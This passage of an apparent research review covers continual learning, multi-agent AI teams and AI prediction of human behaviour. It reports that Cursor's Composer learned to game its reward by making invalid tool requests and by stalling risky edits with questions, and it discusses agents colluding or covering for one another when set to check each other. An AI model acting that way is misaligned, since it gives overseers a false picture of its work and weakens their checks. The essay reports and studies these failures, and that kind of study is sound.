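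Simply mixing safety examples into each round left the score at 64.8 after three rounds. The replay results in *Unforgotten Safety* look better, but the two experiments used different measures, and Guo and colleagues did not test the version of replay that stores the old model's scores.

SafeAnchor slowed the erosion but did not stop it. The model lost about 2 points a round over the five rounds Guo and colleagues ran, and if that continued, its score would halve after about 23 rounds. All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a leading developer can repeat its safety training before it releases anything. The experiments still give good reason to test safety again after every round of training, however harmless the new data seem.

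### How much systems learn from use in late 2026

General-purpose chatbots still run on fixed weights because, according to Lawfare, researchers have yet to make continual learning robust enough for large language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is drawing on a separate database.

Several recent papers propose ways to make a deployed model keep what it learns from use, including *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026). *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the model's reply with the one it would have given had it already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second. When the researchers tried this on real conversations, the model became better at following instructions. *CLaaS* (2026) runs the whole process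 behind an ordinary chat interface, so an agent's weights can change while people use it. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that such techniques may soon work at full scale, and warns that much safety research assumes the weights stay frozen.

Some narrower products already learn from use. The coding tool Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

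0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version every five hours. The software collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the result before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that people kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

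This is quite close to Hinton's description of copies that pool their experience, but the copies here don't change their own weights as they work. One central process does the learning, and each update is tested before release. The gains in that comparison were also modest.

Frequent training also introduced new faults. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. When monitoring showed that Composer was editing less, Cursor changed the reward. Such a fault can grow over a series of updates while each update looks fine compared with the previous one.

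### When memory changes and the weights don't

Most systems may never need to update their weights from use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good memory and a long enough context, meaning the text a model can take in at once, can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. Abbas and colleagues also recommend putting new information into memory first, where people can correct it, and training the weights only on what proves stable.

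Tests of this approach have given mixed results. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights a store built from feedback on their work. On one task, Mistral Large succeeded in none of four runs without the store and three of four with it. On many other tasks, the store made no difference.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights. In one test, the model had to learn to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then to answer biology questions. A method that only rewrites the system prompt raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain vanished after the biology stage. The weights had not changed, so a system can evidently lose old lessons when software rewrites only its prompt to suit a new task. A method that changes the weights while keeping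 the model close to its own earlier outputs did better, finishing with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The same weight-changing method did badly when facts changed. When the researchers trained the model on facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Written notes did well in a different setting, where a growing playbook of advice raised an agent's success on jobs with three linked steps in an email program from 32.4% to 46.5%. These results count against relying on memory for everything, but they don't refute *Prosaic Continual Learning*, because larger models may make better use of long notes.

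Memory also makes it unclear what counts as an update. Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot to give exact doses without warnings, and the software saves a note. A week later, the nurse asks about a drug and gets only a number, where anyone else would also get a caution. The chatbot now answers this nurse differently, even though the company has released nothing and the weights are the ones it tested.

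The note changed the system, because people deal with the whole system and the nurse's now behaves differently. The model would always have responded this way to this note, and deleting the note would restore the old behaviour. But the same would be true of Grok's system prompt, and it would be odd to say that nothing about Grok changed in July 2025. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* takes a similar view of continual learning, which it says can work through memory, revised instructions or new weights as long as use produces a lasting change. Requiring the change to last is sensible, because otherwise every message would count as an update.

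If the note is an update, testing the model once is not enough. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk about systems that keep learning, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Memory can make such tests unreliable even when the model itself doesn't change, because the tests may not have included the notes that now shape its answers.

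Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how far a system has drifted:

D = the probability that two successive versions handle the same request differently

Handling here means the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the new version handles 30 out of 1,000 test requests differently, D is 3%. The nurse's case would not count towards D, because the chatbot answers both with and without the note, and the only difference is the missing warning. Abbas and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend checking the content of answers as well. For a chatbot with memory, that would mean checking answers with many different users' notes, even though all the users are on the same version of the model.

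## What happens when many AI agents work together

Suppose a bank uses five AI agents to assess whether a company is a safe borrower. It could have each agent answer alone and take the majority view. It could make one agent the coordinator, which sends the others to read the accounts, the news and the court records and then combines what they find. It could let all five message one another until they agree. Or one of its agents could deal with the borrower's agent on a platform that neither the bank nor the borrower runs.

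The main ways to connect agents differ in what passes between the agents and in how much of it a person can see.

| Arrangement | What passes between agents | Where a person can look |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, pooled answers | Nothing, since each agent sends only its final answer | The answers, side by side |
| Coordinator and workers | Tasks go out to the workers and results come back | The coordinator's record of tasks and results |
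| Direct messages | Messages among all the agents, and often changes to shared files | The message log and file history, if the software keeps them |
| Shared platform | Posts, offers and replies between different owners' agents | The public posts, but usually not each agent's instructions or memory |

Agents that message each other directly can leave a very full record. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that runs up to 1,024 agents without a coordinator. Each agent announces in a shared log which subtask it is taking, sends messages through a chat server, and stores its work in Git, which records every change to a file. People could trace most decisions afterwards, but they could not follow a thousand agents' messages as they arrive.

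### When a team does better than one agent

Agents that communicate have to use computing power to read and write messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when this communication is worth the computing power it uses. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: separate agents, a coordinator with workers, agents that debate, and a hybrid in which a coordinator's workers can also message each other. They tested 260 combinations of setup, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task. The teams had the same overall computing budget as the single agent, so they couldn't do better just by using more computing power.

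| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

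Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read a company's official filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short chain of steps with little to divide. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stone and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

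Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. The office tasks are a partial exception, since a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and debating agents did slightly better.

Separate agents did worst on five of the six tasks. The software in this experiment just joined their answers together, without a vote or any comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how better ways of pooling answers would perform. Kim and colleagues estimate that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents.

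A coordinator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer. Teams with a coordinator had an 8.3% rate of overlooking something already established, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But more communication could introduce new mistakes. Misread messages and clashes over tasks occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in teams where workers communicated only with the coordinator.

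### Why extra agents stop helping

Even perfect coordination can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a job can be divided among agents, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and a thousand agents at most 9.9 times as fast. If only half can be divided, no number of agents can finish it more than twice as fast as one.

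Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. The typical team fell short even of Amdahl's limit. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started functions that depended on others not yet written. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, the self-organised teams coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could pick up the unfinished work.

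The number of possible conversations also grows quickly as agents are added. Five agents can form 10 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. If there is a coordinator, each worker needs only a channel to the coordinator.

A team of AI agents may beat a single agent because it makes several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, looked for this in nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt by one agent, the team did no better than repeated attempts without communication. In one of the studies, averaged over 14 pairs of models and tests, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a vote among five separate attempts was right 74.7% of the time. When the five agents then debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%.

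Debate can lower accuracy because agents also talk each other out of right answers. Suppose one round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. If a fraction p of agents start out right, the fraction afterwards is

new p = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If agents are right with probability p, and working together corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b, their accuracy becomes p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. This is lower than p whenever p is above a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right half the time improve to 60%, but agents that are right 80% of the time drop to 78%, because they have more right answers to spoil. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' teams helped least where one agent was already good.

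If every agent has the same evidence, messages between them can't add any. Messages can still help by giving the agents more time to think, but further attempts at the task can help too. Agents with different evidence have more to gain from talking. This would be true of the bank's agents if one had the accounts and another the court records. But agents don't always manage to combine their evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents with different clues debated a question with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

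*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a way to use a small trial to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence rather than repeat one another's mistakes, and whether adding more agents would still help.

### From eight agents to ten thousand

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and doubted that much larger teams would work under a fixed budget. Several later experiments let the budget grow with the team. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), going from one agent to 16 raised a small model's score on a web search test from 38.1% to 65.3%. How the agents were organised mattered as much as how many there were. With about the same amount of computing, eight agents in this paper's system scored 60.0%, while 16 in a rival system scored 26.0%. On software repairs, the gains levelled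 off after eight agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that teams of about eight were the most economical, because each agent used more tokens in larger teams.

Agensh went much further, with up to 1,024 agents in one experiment. The agents received a working copy of pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, but no source code or internet access. They had six hours to write a program that behaved the same way. One agent's program passed 33.89% of the tests, 128 agents' program passed 50.94%, and 1,024 agents' program passed 55.06%. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added about 4 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues kept the time limit fixed and let the amount of computing grow, so the experiment shows what a large team can do by a deadline, but not whether one agent with far more time could do as well.

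Extra agents also help more at some stages of a job than at others. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat a single agent on the same kind of task but cost three to seven times as much. Adding planners, which explored how the original program behaved, kept improving the result as the team grew. Adding programmers stopped helping beyond four, because they split the code into more files for the lead agent to fit together. A team with a strong lead and cheap planners achieved 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of its added cost.

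The largest multi-agent run with a published account is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

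OpenAI staff organised part of this work. They divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally, and asked some to prove that the equations' solutions always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when it became available during the run, so the run combined copying, connecting and updating.

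The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 7,500 hours to read them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public prices of its GPT-6 Astra model. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes output would cost about $6.5 million.

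In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a smaller group of about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". A database search divides easily, so Amdahl's law places little limit on the speedup from adding agents. Proofs are harder to divide because one step often depends on another, although many agents can try different approaches at once.

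Both results led to disputes over credit. OpenAI had started after hearing rumours about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, which it says it never saw. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen scientist said the enzyme finding matched research the team had been sharing with Claude.

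It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI's model was new and, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also published no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. A group of 100 agents could solve the related problem, which suggests that the model's capability explains much of the result.

### Habits that form between agents

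Groups of agents can also develop habits that nobody gave them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language model agents play a naming game. In each round, they paired the agents at random, and both agents in a pair scored if they picked the same name from a list. Each agent knew only about its own recent games, yet the groups settled on a shared name.

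The groups also favoured some names over others. Given Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M, and given X and Y, all 40 settled on X. Given F and J, only 24 of 40 settled on F, which could easily be chance. Agents sometimes had a favourite from the start, such as A when they could choose any letter. But a group could also favour one name even when its members, tested alone, had no preference. Each successful match makes both players more likely to use that name again, so a small bias in how agents react to their early games can grow.

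The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name. The number needed depended on the model and on the name already in use.

A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. If a tenth of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance that three or more of its last five partners were committed, so few agents switch and the new name stalls at about 11% of the group. If a quarter is committed, about 10% of the ordinary agents switch at first, raising the new name's share of the group to about 33%. At that level, about 20% of the ordinary agents would use it, and it keeps spreading until all the agents have adopted it.

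An outsider who can add agents to a group might therefore change how the whole group behaves without altering any weights or prompts, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this. However, conventions form easily in this game because agents score only by agreeing.

More complicated habits appeared in Agensh, where every agent had the same prompt apart from its identification number. In the group of 128, agents began to choose reviewers according to their earlier work, and two agents agreed on a procedure for combining code that others then adopted. In the group of 1,024, several agents specialised in combining other agents' work. The prompt had told all of them to cooperate by claiming tasks, checking results and merging their work, but nobody had assigned these roles.

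### What agents do on Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and people can only watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so a large share of the agents had never started a discussion.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 AI agents for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and their posts drifted from the personalities they had declared. They objected when others broke a community's habits. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies, though agents usually left quarrels before they got worse.

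People shape much of how agents behave together by writing their instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent follows text files in which its owner sets out its beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set of instructions, used by researchers, that gives the agent "FULL autonomy" and directs it not to wait for human input. An agent that starts arguments under these instructions is acting independently because a person told it to.

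*Form Without Function* (2026) used changes in the agents' instructions to separate the influence of instructions from that of the underlying models. When firm rules changed, the amount of posting, commenting, upvoting and spam changed overnight, so these depended on instructions. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which points to the underlying models. The study also found that agents hardly ever argue and that votes carry little information. This is hard to reconcile with *MoltNet*'s finding about upvotes, unless a popular post leads to more posting for other reasons, such as an owner noticing it and making the agent more active.

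*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may be a thin imitation of human conversation, or that agents' social life, if they have one, looks very different from ours. Either way, Moltbook is weak evidence that agents left to themselves form societies, but better evidence of how quickly agents belonging to many owners can change their behaviour when they share a set of instructions.

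### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents overwrote one another's files or Waymo's cars blocked one another in San Francisco. Conflict means that agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. If a bank's agent wants a high interest rate and a borrower's a low one, and both hold out too long, a loan that would have suited both the bank and the borrower falls through. Collusion means that agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Rival shops' pricing agents might each learn that the other won't undercut it, and customers would pay more even though no person had agreed to fix prices.

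Better communication between agents should reduce miscoordination, but it could make collusion easier. This matters for any plan to have some agents check others, because covering for another agent is also a form of cooperation. The report lists seven conditions that raise the risks, including differences in what agents know, pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others, and "emergent agency", where a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.

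### Could general ability first appear in a network?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills, rather than as the single very capable model that most discussions describe. For many jobs, a narrow specialist is cheaper than a model that can do everything. If specialists can find one another and hand over work, the network may handle jobs that none of its members could, much as a company can build an aeroplane that no employee could build alone.

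If this happened, there might be no developer who had built or tested the whole system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the resulting gap between checking each agent and being sure of the system they form.

The large runs of 2026 point partly the other way. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were copies of one general model, and the company began the project because of a jump in that model's abilities. If leading models become general faster than markets of specialists develop, the network will add speed and breadth to abilities each copy already has. The results for teams are another difficulty, because agents can trade only the separable parts of a job, and a long chain of dependent steps gains little from a larger network. The aeroplane company also has employees trained in different fields, whereas copies of one model share most of their skills and blind spots.

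The patchwork idea is more convincing as a reason to test groups of agents than as a prediction of where AGI will come from. Another possible objection to the prediction is that a market in which thousands of agents buy and sell services isn't itself intelligent, any more than a city is. This matters less for safety, because a network that could plan and carry out a cyberattack would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

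### When is a network one agent?

Harari thought of two connected cars at a junction as parts of one algorithm. Whether that makes them one agent depends on where the decisions happen. Kim and colleagues define a single agent as a system with one "reasoning locus", meaning that one loop does all the observing, planning and acting. By this test, two cars that each plan their own route are two agents, even if they run identical software or tell each other their plans. If a central computer plans both routes and the cars only follow them, the whole system is one agent.

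The test is clear but may miss something about groups in the middle. *Distributional AGI Safety* draws on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a corporation can be an agent because its judgements can differ from those of its members. Their best-known example also applies to the junction. Suppose three cars share what they see, and a car should go only if the lane is clear and the signal allows it.

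| | Is the lane clear? | Does the signal allow it? | Should the car go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Car 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the network takes a vote on each fact and then applies the rule, it sends the car forward, even though two of the three cars would have waited. Nobody could predict this decision from the cars' conclusions alone, because it depends on the network's procedure.

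If the car hits a cyclist and one company runs all three cars, that company is answerable whether we count one agent or three. But the count affects the investigation, because examining the cars one at a time would miss the fault, which lies partly in how the network combines their votes. The company would have to test the cars together and record the votes as well as each car's own decisions.

If the cars came from three companies, each could show that its own software had followed the agreed rules. Blaming the network itself would do little for the cyclist, because a network of cars can't pay damages. Unlike a corporation, it has no legal right to own property and no one legally empowered to act for it. Either whoever chose the voting rule would have to be held responsible, or the companies would have to agree on how to share responsibility before their cars met.

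## How well AI systems predict people

In the 2018 National Geographic interview, Harari suggested that algorithms might come to understand people better than they understand themselves. In the Atlantic article, he suggested that an AI could one day choose what students should study better than they do. Students decide under pressure from parents, friends and professors, don't really know what it takes to succeed in a profession, and may misjudge their own strengths.

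Understanding people better could mean at least four things. An AI system might predict what share of this year's students will choose law, how one student will answer a question about law, or whether that student will be practising law at 35. It might also predict what would change the student's mind, such as a scholarship or a week in a law office. A system can do one of these well and another badly, just as a pollster can predict an election result correctly without knowing how any particular person voted.

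### Facebook Likes and personality

An early result made Harari's claim look close to true. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes. A computer model learned which Likes went with which traits. For example, liking Salvador Dalí or meditation went with openness to experience. Friends and relatives also judged some of the volunteers' personalities, using a 10-item questionnaire.

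The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. Squaring these figures shows that the model's judgements accounted for 31% of the differences between people's scores, and the friends' judgements for 24%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

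This comparison measured judges' accuracy against people's own descriptions of themselves, so it could not show that any judge knew them better than they did. Another result comes closer to Harari's claim. The model's personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than friends' judgements did, and predicted some outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores. But a personality score leaves out most of what people know about themselves. Asking a friend whether they smoke, for example, will usually give a more accurate answer than either the model's score or the questionnaire score.

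### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether rich data could predict events in people's lives (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). Researchers received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected from a child's birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

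The organisers scored the 160 teams with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is 89% (√0.8) as large as the error from guessing the average at a score of 0.2, and 97% as large at 0.05.

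A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The teams used widely varying methods, but combining their predictions helped little because the predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. All the teams tended to make large errors on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades.

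The contest took place in 2017, so a current system might predict more accurately from the same data. Very different methods gave similar results, though, which suggests that the improvement would be small. Salganik and colleagues warn against generalising too far, because predictability may depend on the outcome, the data and the time between them.

### When 96% right means little

The share of correct predictions is easier to grasp than R², but it can make a weak model look strong. Suppose landlords evict 50 of a city's 1,000 tenants in a year. A model predicts that 20 tenants will be evicted, and 15 of them are, so it misses 35 of the 50 evictions. It is also right about 945 of the other 980 tenants, which makes 960 of its 1,000 predictions correct, or 96%. Guessing that nobody will be evicted would score 95%.

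Scores can also look too low, because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common correction, which divides a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model predicts 72% correctly, its scaled score is 90%.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to use this correction, and has since been revised with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey,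 test and games. The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would.

| | Simple guess | Model with demographics | Model with interview and survey answers | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions (share right) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality (average error, 1–5 scale) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
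| Economic games (average error, 0–1 scale) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The simple guess is the most common answer in the sample for the survey and the sample average for the other two. The model was never given the answers it had to predict.

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a scaled score of 92% on the survey, which sounds nearly perfect. But guessing the most common answer gets 75% by the same method. A more informative figure is how much of the distance between the simple guess and the person's own consistency the model covers:

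(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

The model covers about half of that distance on personality and none of it on the economic games. Its 67% on survey answers is still substantial, and nearly all of it came from the interviews and surveys. Knowing someone's age, race, sex and politics contributed only about one percentage point.

A model can get a scaled score above 100% without predicting people better than they could predict themselves. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying yes 80% of the time. Two of that person's answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. Its scaled score would be 118% (80% divided by 68%).

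### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model instructed to answer as one real person, using that person's records. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for creating such twins, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies in which the same people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article and attitudes toward hiring algorithms.

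Accuracy in this test measures how close a prediction is to the actual answer. On a scale of 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off scores 83%, so even random guesses score quite high.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| A model told 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
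| A model told the person's 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The extra answers raised the correlation without a clear gain in accuracy, which can happen because the two measure different things. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the second model correctly predicts which person gave the higher rating. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

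These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues. Peng and colleagues mainly used an older model, GPT-4.1, which may be part of the reason, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version got a correlation above 0.232. The difference in questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, which people also discuss in a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Personality scores are much less informative about whether someone will share a particular article. Richer information didn't improve predictions for the economic games in Park and colleagues' own study either, which fits this explanation.

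Later studies have also found little gain from personal data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, on the same dataset, twins were 76.5% accurate with demographics alone and 75.7% with 500 of the person's answers. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), interview transcripts made twins' free-text answers more like those of real consumers, but the gains in predicting their ratings and rankings were too small to be sure of.

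### Averages are easier than individuals

Predicting a group is easier than predicting one person because many individual differences cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether an AI model could predict which of two groups would score higher on opinion questions. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real ones. Using the national figure gave 5.6%, so the AI model was a modest improvement on a simple method.

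A model can predict a group's average response while predicting almost nothing about how its members differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used digital twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments. In one, the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and at the experiments' actual sizes, the twins couldn't make up for losing even a tenth of the human participants.

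Centaur, a model of human choices that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, shows the same split. They trained one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, including in some new experiments, but it has done less well in other researchers' tests. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked it 2nd of 20 models at matching the spread of a population's behaviour and 18th at predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues' twins also did worse when they ran on Centaur than on GPT, although Centaur's older Llama model or the format of the questions may explain this.

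In Huang and colleagues' tests, the leading general-purpose chatbots predicted individuals better than Centaur did, but their answers varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's did, compared with 93% for Centaur. Given all but one of a person's answers to a 50-question personality test, even the best model predicted the missing answer correctly only 49% of the time.

The highest scores in late 2026 come from Chiron, a model trained on more varied records (questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments). Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), who built Chiron, argue in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that models such as Centaur can learn shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. For example, a model might learn that people usually repeat their last choice, and then fail to predict an experiment that gives people reasons to switch. Chiron also learned to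 score people on 109 psychological traits, so that its predictions would draw on something more general than one task.

Averaged over 29 kinds of question, Chiron predicted 50.4% of people's withheld answers, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Its advantage shrank on the four kinds of question left out of its prediction training, where it scored 39.1% and the best of the other models scored 37.0%. Most of what it had learned evidently applied to the kinds of question it had practised.

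### Knowing what would change someone's behaviour

Forecasting what people will do doesn't show how to change it. Suppose two gym members each have a 50% chance of cancelling next month. A reminder email would lower one member's chance to 30%, but it would annoy the other and raise theirs to 60%. Even if the gym knew exactly how likely each member was to cancel without an email, it still wouldn't know which member to email.

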